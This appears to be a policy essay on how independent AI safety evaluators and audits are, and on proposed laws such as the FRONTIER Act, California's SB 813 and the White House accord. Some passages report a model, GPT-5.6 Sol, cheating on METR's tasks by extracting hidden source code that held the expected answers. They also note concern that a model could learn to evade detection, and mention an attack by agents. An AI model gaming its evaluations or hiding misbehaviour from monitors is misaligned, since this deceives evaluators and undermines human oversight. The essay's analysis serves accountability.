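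The post contains findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust, though an evaluator could have published only the one its client preferred. If OpenAI had refused to approve the post, however, the public might never have learned of these findings.

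METR drafted a summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR worked on the same terms for Claude Opus 5.5, with access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). The sign-off protects METR from having to endorse a statement it thinks is false, but gives less protection against small changes of emphasis. Such changes can matter a lot, as Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" showed. METR could address this by publishing its draft or listing the substantive changes, much as it disclosed how many issues Anthropic had fixed before its 2025 review came out.

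The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no approval rights over it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits in response. This is a clear improvement, but the companies could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

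Any company could also leave before approving the release of its information, without the public knowing. Suppose 100 companies join such a project, 24 of them have a serious problem, and half of those 24 leave when they see what the evaluator has found. The share of companies with a serious problem then falls from 24% to 14% (12 of the remaining 88), even if the evaluator reports honestly on every company that stays. This is similar to opinion shopping, except that the company avoids a bad opinion without seeking a better one.

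### Paying assessors

According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It pays in cash or in free use of its models, and payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor on a fixed fee may still want the next contract.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Assessors need written approval before publishing research done under the contract, and the standard definition of confidential information includes the contract's terms. An assessor bound by that definition could not freely tell readers how much control OpenAI had over a report. The agreements OpenAI signed a year later are better in this respect because they let evaluators describe their working conditions.

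OpenAI's reporting on the outside review of its gpt-oss models also deserves copying. Before releasing the models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can therefore see where OpenAI overruled its reviewers, which they could not have learned from a statement that "outside experts reviewed our methods."

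### Moving evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, in a passage quoted by Gyges. Krywko reported that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

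Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator six days later. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Six METR staff now have equipment and a workspace at the company. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

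Accenture has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic pays it fees, and Accenture uses Claude Code heavily. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). More capacity is badly needed, but an evaluator that has invested so much alongside a client will be reluctant to damage the relationship.

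OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. It has six people at OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
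- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right. Useful contract work can make models safer without giving the public much assurance.

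Two of the restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The public most needs an evaluator for these models, because outsiders have no other way to test them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may stop evaluators from repeating rumors, but it could also suppress a warning from an employee who has no documents to prove it.

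The contracts partly make up for this. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. Someone other than OpenAI's managers will therefore see the evidence, although the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

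### Loyalty and deep access

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that embedded evaluators will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. "They go to staff drinks nights on Friday night and they enjoy it," he told Krywko. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Boeing's experience partly supports their concern, because its authorized representatives worked among the people whose aircraft they certified, though Boeing also controlled the representatives' pay.

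The best argument for giving evaluators inside access is that some claims can't be tested from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If the next model misbehaved less, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. To find out, METR would need to see how OpenAI trained the model and what OpenAI's internal monitors recorded. An evaluator that stays outside to protect its independence might therefore give an impartial opinion that is of very little use.

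Chiodo also thinks evaluators need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Friendships are hard to prevent with that kind of access. Evaluators could reduce the risk by keeping each posting short and by having colleagues who never worked at the company write the final conclusions, though those colleagues would still depend on what the embedded team chose to tell them.

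### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, tried to set minimum terms in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for evaluators.

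The letter's main conditions are:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it.
- No payment or other reward may depend on the findings.
- Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should disclose and mitigate possible conflicts of interest.
- The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process.
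- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation.

The letter doesn't forbid fees, so Anthropic could pay Accenture and still comply with the condition on payment. But their other dealings seem to conflict with the ban on significant commercial business. Anthropic's own test is whether an evaluator depends on Anthropic financially, which is easier for Accenture to pass because Accenture is so large. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce doesn't meet the letter's condition on access, and a blanket ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond the redactions the letter allows.

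The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page standard for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, and METR completed it for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its work at OpenAI.

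### Jobs before and after an evaluation

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it even if the evaluation is unpaid. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether the staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no to this question for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

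That criticism of the checklist is right, but the standard as a whole is stricter. Job talks are clearly a potential conflict of interest, so the standard's general requirement should cover them. METR did disclose the talks, and its list of disclosures is Bak-Coleman's evidence for them. But the general requirement is easy to overlook. Bak-Coleman found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

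The Forum could easily fix this by adding a question about job offers to AEF-1 and setting a disclosure period similar to that of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Disclosure would not make the evaluator impartial, so it would be better still to take anyone negotiating a job with a developer off that developer's evaluation. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors provide for cool-off periods, which presumably limit such job moves, and American auditors have had a one-year waiting period since 2002.

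Barring everyone who had worked for an AI developer in the past four years from evaluating models would exclude many of those who understand how the models are built, because the field is so small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from the leading developers are well suited to this work. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer would keep much more of that expertise available.

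### Donors and competitors with a stake

An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs other funders. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its own primary funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which the evaluator METR split off. METR appears to have mostly ended its tie to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

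Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds across the Forum's members that wealthy people both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

How much influence such donors have is unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if a harsh report hurt the company. But people who fund AI safety presumably want to know about dangers, and neither critic shows that a donor has tried to change a finding. Donors could also have an indirect influence if evaluators avoid annoying the few funders they have. Requiring evaluators to name their large donors, and any stakes they know those donors hold in AI companies, would at least let readers consider whether donors influenced the findings.

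METR also accepts free use of developers' models for research. Gyges argues that this is worth millions of dollars and that an organisation dependent on it isn't financially independent. If METR uses Claude only to evaluate Claude, the free use is just a form of access. The argument is stronger if METR also relies on free models for its other research, because the developer is then in effect subsidising that research and losing the subsidy would hurt METR.

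A conflict of interest can also make an assessment too harsh, for example when a competitor of the company being assessed has invested in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 forbids control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by a rival, although it does require the evaluator to disclose a rival's shareholding. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, we would expect the assessment to be biased against OpenAI.

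### Friends and spouses

METR led the outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the most serious concern, that he was on the board during the investigation, but he and OpenAI may have begun discussing the appointment before it ended.

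In its own policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test of independence in appearance. But METR applies it to itself, and people tend to see bias in others more easily than in themselves, as the forensic psychologists did. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with what depends on METR's reputation, and it would provide a check on METR's own judgment.

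Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company with thousands. Size matters less if evaluators examine a sample, as public inspectors do when they check auditors' work. But the small team that estimated Anthropic's speed-up could not also have verified all of the company's safety commitments.

METR's statements support part of Gyges's case. In an earlier one, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore implies more oversight than METR claims to provide. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can call on the power of the state.

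### Dependence on future access

The hardest conflict of interest to remove is the evaluator's need for the developer's future cooperation. METR acknowledged that its reliance on "strong working relationships with companies" affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. This reliance was one reason METR let companies leave silently and did not contest more of their redactions. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might have found those especially useful.

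METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Any careful author would drop such a claim, but doing so would still bias the report if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak, and readers can't tell whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to believe. But by its own account, its relationship with developers influenced its work even when it had no fee at stake.

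Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't deal with this kind of pressure. The Forum's open letter goes a little further by calling for protection from retaliation, but the safeguards it names concern lawsuits and funding. A developer that dislikes a report can still praise the evaluator's work and invite someone else next time.

Publicity gives evaluators some protection against removal. Anthropic would look bad if it removed METR soon after announcing its arrival, particularly if METR had just published a critical report. The protection is weaker for a short pilot, because a developer can let it expire without explaining why. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI was due to start in early December 2026. The two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while still negotiating access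 for the next assessment.

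## Laws and pledges that require outside checks of AI developers

A law could require AI developers to give outside evaluators access rather than leave it to each developer's goodwill. Since early 2026, four American states have passed measures on AI audits, members of Congress have introduced a bill that would license assessors, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. Almost all of these schemes still let developers choose their own auditors.

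### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

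The outside auditor must assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company plans to monitor one in every hundred of its model's sessions for hacking and does so, the controls are operating as intended, even if that is far too few.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that ignored a bad report would face no penalty under the accord.

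The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. They must form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

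Companies will therefore choose their auditors before they set the standards to be checked. That could be useful if an experienced auditor persuades a company to set stricter standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards in January will be checking its own work later in the year, and the accord has no rule against this. Companies also have only four weeks to find an auditor, so we expect some to choose firms they already work with.

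The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. In the meantime, Desai wants the companies to set minimum qualifications for assessors, and assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work. Both measures would help, though minimum qualifications would also bring business to established firms like hers.

### How licensed verifiers would work

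The most popular proposal for a legal requirement relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. Details differ, but the basic scheme works like this:

1. The government sets a safety outcome, such as adequate protection against catastrophes, without specifying how developers must achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence and explain how they would test whether a developer has achieved that outcome.
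3. The government licenses those whose methods and independence it finds satisfactory.
4. A developer hires one of the licensed IVOs.
5. The IVO examines the developer and reports on what it finds.
6. The government monitors the IVOs and takes away the licence of any that do poor work.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

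Their main argument is that AI changes so quickly that a technical rule written this year may be useless next year. They add that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, whereas a private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new law. They also expect competition to push verifiers to find better methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the main federal bill because it would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

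This is a good argument against fixing the tests in a statute, but a weaker one for private verifiers, because a law could also let a government agency update the tests. The argument also doesn't require developers to choose their own verifier. The government has to approve a list of qualified IVOs anyway, so it could assign each developer one from that list.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and their other precautions are good enough.

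The second check deals with the main weakness of the White House accord, since a developer could no longer satisfy its assessor just by following a poor plan. But the standard the IVO would apply is very hard to measure. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

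Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1% a year should pass the model, because the expected cost is $10 billion a year, but one that puts it at 3% should fail the model, because the expected cost is $30 billion. Neither IVO could prove the other's estimate wrong. The more a standard leaves to judgment, the more a conflict of interest can affect the result, as the experiment with forensic psychologists suggested.

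The bill's reporting rules are much better than current practice. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have a week to file a supplementary report, which should be quicker than METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report.

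Access would no longer be voluntary either. The developer would have to give the IVO the unredacted records, staff interviews and systems it reasonably needs, and the IVO would have to report any material limits on its access. A developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is a large sum, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford it.

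Developers could still redact the public version, but only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests. They would have to describe what they removed and why. The Commerce Department could read the full text and decide whether a redaction was justified. Such a review would have been useful for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

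The bill is less clear about what would happen after a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. The government would receive that opinion. The bill sets fines for breaking its rules, such as those on access and reporting, but none for rejecting the IVO's advice. Unless regulations required corrective action, a developer could apparently admit to a weakness, decline to fix it and carry on. If the IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, however, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

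The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). We know of no vote on it since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Illinois, California, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. From 2028, the largest developers will need an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition offered input on the bill's wording, so it is not a neutral observer.

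The Coalition compares AI auditors to accountants, who risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and it cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron. That example works better as a warning, because fear for its reputation did not keep Andersen honest.

California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which AI developers may hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

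SB 813 requires each IVO to send the state an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include what the IVO found at any developer. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about an IVO's procedures without learning whether it ever fails a developer. Adding each IVO's pass rate to the report would be an easy improvement. A high rate wouldn't prove that an IVO was lenient, because safer developers might have chosen it, but it would help the regulator decide which IVOs to examine more closely.

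A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of one version, an auditor could not negotiate for a job with a company while helping to audit it. If the law had covered the autumn assessment, such a rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. Auditors who break the rules could be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general.

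Connecticut is running a multiyear pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it, according to AI Frontiers. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea and recommend legislation.

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would override state laws that put new duties on developers in areas such as auditing, according to BillTrack50. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed a uniform standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Uniform rules would save developers money and prevent duplicate audits. But states could no longer test stricter arrangements, such as assigning auditors at random, and learn from each other's results.

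The table compares the schemes with the clearest terms.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | The company | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, if it wants one |
| Who pays | Presumably the company | The developer; not by result | Presumably the developer; conflict rules left to regulations | The developer may; not by result |
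| Who licenses the assessor | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department | State agency |
| Who receives the report | A committee of the company's board | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy | Government and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | The law doesn't say |
| What follows a bad report | The committee should see that problems are fixed | Possible fines for breaking the framework | A required response; suspension if the danger is imminent | Nothing set by the law |

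### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to test their most advanced models and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. The developer chooses the evaluators. It can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

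That second exception is understandable because competent evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to search hard for one. A developer could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can appoint independent experts to do so, a power that the American schemes mostly lack. The developer does not choose the experts, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. This is closer to a public inspection than to a commissioned audit. Its effect will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

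### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

AI Frontiers argues that independent verification organizations (IVOs) have a financial incentive that could conflict with high standards, because the developers they certify would typically select and pay them. Competition makes this worse if verifiers attract developers by offering an easier pass rather than faster, cheaper or more accurate work.

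Supporters of IVOs reply that licensing prevents this. Fathom stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom promotes IVOs and so has an interest in their success, but the reply has some force because the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a strong reason to write down their doubts. An IVO's licence would have to be revoked if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

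Licensing removes the worst verifiers but still lets developers choose the most lenient of the rest. Suppose five licensed IVOs would catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of serious flaws. If every developer picks the most lenient, only 50% of serious flaws are caught. Revoking that IVO's licence raises the share to 60%, because developers move to the next most lenient. Assigning developers to the original five at random would catch 70% on average, without revoking any licence.

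Real developers won't all look for the weakest check, because some want to find their own flaws. Developers also may not know which IVO is weakest, though those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to find out.

The threat of revoking licences is also effective only if someone is likely to discover the IVO's mistakes, which could take decades if the IVO has underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe. A regulator with only two or three IVOs might also hesitate to close one, much as prosecutors may have hesitated to destroy another large accounting firm after Andersen's collapse.

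The FRONTIER Act would weaken another reason for IVOs to be careful by protecting licensed ones from most lawsuits. If an AI catastrophe occurred, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without any protection, few organisations might take the job, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But instead of fully protecting IVOs against claims for carelessness, Congress could cap their liability at, say, several years of fees, so that a careless IVO could still lose money.

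In the bill's favour, it would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are. These reports might reveal whether many developers were choosing the same lenient IVO.

### Legal protection for certified developers

Some versions of the IVO model give developers legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have created a presumption that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when it caused an injury, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). To win, the injured person would have had to overcome that presumption. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. A weaker version without the presumption became law, although AI Frontiers writes that the bill failed.

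A presumption like this makes a certificate more valuable to a developer whose model is dangerous. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident that leads to a $2 billion claim, and would lose the case 50% of the time without a certificate and 20% of the time with one. The certificate saves it $60 million on average (0.10 × 0.30 × $2 billion). A more reckless developer with a 30% chance of the same accident saves $180 million, so it can afford to pay three times as much for a certificate. It is also the developer that most needs a lenient verifier to get one.

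Tax opinions had a similar effect when they protected clients from penalties, but a legal presumption could shift losses onto injured people as well as the government.

Supporters can fairly say that developers will not join a voluntary scheme without some reward. California's final law offers very little, making an audit carried out to a recognised standard only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. That seems sensible, because the other side can ask who chose the auditor and what the auditor was allowed to see. A legislature that wanted to offer more protection could limit it to developers who accept an assigned verifier. In *Canal*, the US Tax Court similarly refused to protect a client who relied on an adviser with an obvious conflict of interest.

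### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the IVOs with a requirement that developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too low a premium and loses money when the developer causes harm. This gives the insurer a financial reason to be accurate, which an assessor on a fixed fee lacks. Insurers could hire technical evaluators to inspect developers, and those evaluators would work for a client that wants to know about any problems.

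Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how America's first mutual fire insurer, founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752, encouraged people in Philadelphia to build with brick. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which have offered safety training and used devices that monitor driving. After selling a policy, an insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so they would probably benefit if more firms needed insurance.

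Fires and car crashes happen often enough for insurers to learn what causes them, but AI catastrophes don't. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, adds that insurers can't set sensible prices because they can't see which models their customers are using or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and even then never developed good ways to verify customers' security. An insurer covering a few developers could demand much better access than one covering thousands of ordinary businesses, but it would still have little data on past losses.

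Catastrophes are also too large for an ordinary policy. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A safety measure that halves the risk would save society $50 million a year on average, but would save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to insist on the measure if it costs more than $500,000 a year. Removing the cap wouldn't help much, because an insurer can't pay more than it has.

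Developers would also shop around for insurance. The insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest premium, and it may sincerely believe its estimate. A car insurer that makes this mistake soon loses money, but an insurer that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe could collect premiums for years and look better run than its cautious competitors.

Insurance therefore looks most useful for moderately large harms that happen fairly often, such as hacking by AI agents or costly software failures. An insurer would be a better choice than the developer to commission assessments of these risks. Insurance is much less convincing as a check on the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act is mainly meant to prevent.

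### Government assessors

There are only about five leading AI developers, so a government body might be able to assess them all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. A government assessor doesn't need to win clients, and developers can't replace it with a more lenient one.

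The same analysis points out a danger in a proposed framework that would require government testing before release. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. Developers would therefore benefit if the government had too few staff to finish on time. Public assessors also face pressure from their superiors. Managers at the US aviation regulator, for example, sided with Boeing against their own experts.

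A government could combine public and private assessment by having a small public team inspect some of the IVOs' work, much as public inspectors examine a sample of company audits. This would require fewer specialists than assessing every developer from scratch. Public inspection is also the American auditing reform with the best evidence behind it.

Readers need to know how thorough an assessment was, whoever did it. Supporters of outside audits have proposed grading them by depth, from a brief review of one system up to continuous monitoring that could detect deliberate deception by the developer. Grades would make it harder for a company to present a three-week review as a year of close inspection, but the company could still choose a lenient assessor at each grade.

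### Assigned assessors, pooled fees and repeat checks

Factory auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful after researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their readings. None of the American AI schemes described here assigns assessors or pools their fees. In Europe, the closest equivalent to assignment is the Commission's power to appoint its own experts, but it can do so only when it decides to investigate.

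The FRONTIER Act comes closest to having assessors' work repeated. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, and an IVO that repeats its own assessment has a reason to reach the same conclusion. It also doesn't require any repeat assessments, so an administration that is busy or friendly to developers could order none.

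Regulations could fix both problems fairly cheaply. If six developers each received two reports a year, rechecking a random 20% would require only two or three repeat assessments. A second IVO could rerun the tests, read the same records and judge whether the results and records supported the first IVO's conclusions.

Pooled payment would also fit into the bill fairly easily. Developers would already have to pay the Commerce Department a fee to cover the cost of registering them. The department could collect a second fee to pay IVOs, with larger developers paying more. It would then make sense for the department to also assign IVOs to developers, for several years at a time. The bill already provides for most of the institutions this system would need, so the main change would be that developers no longer choose their verifiers.
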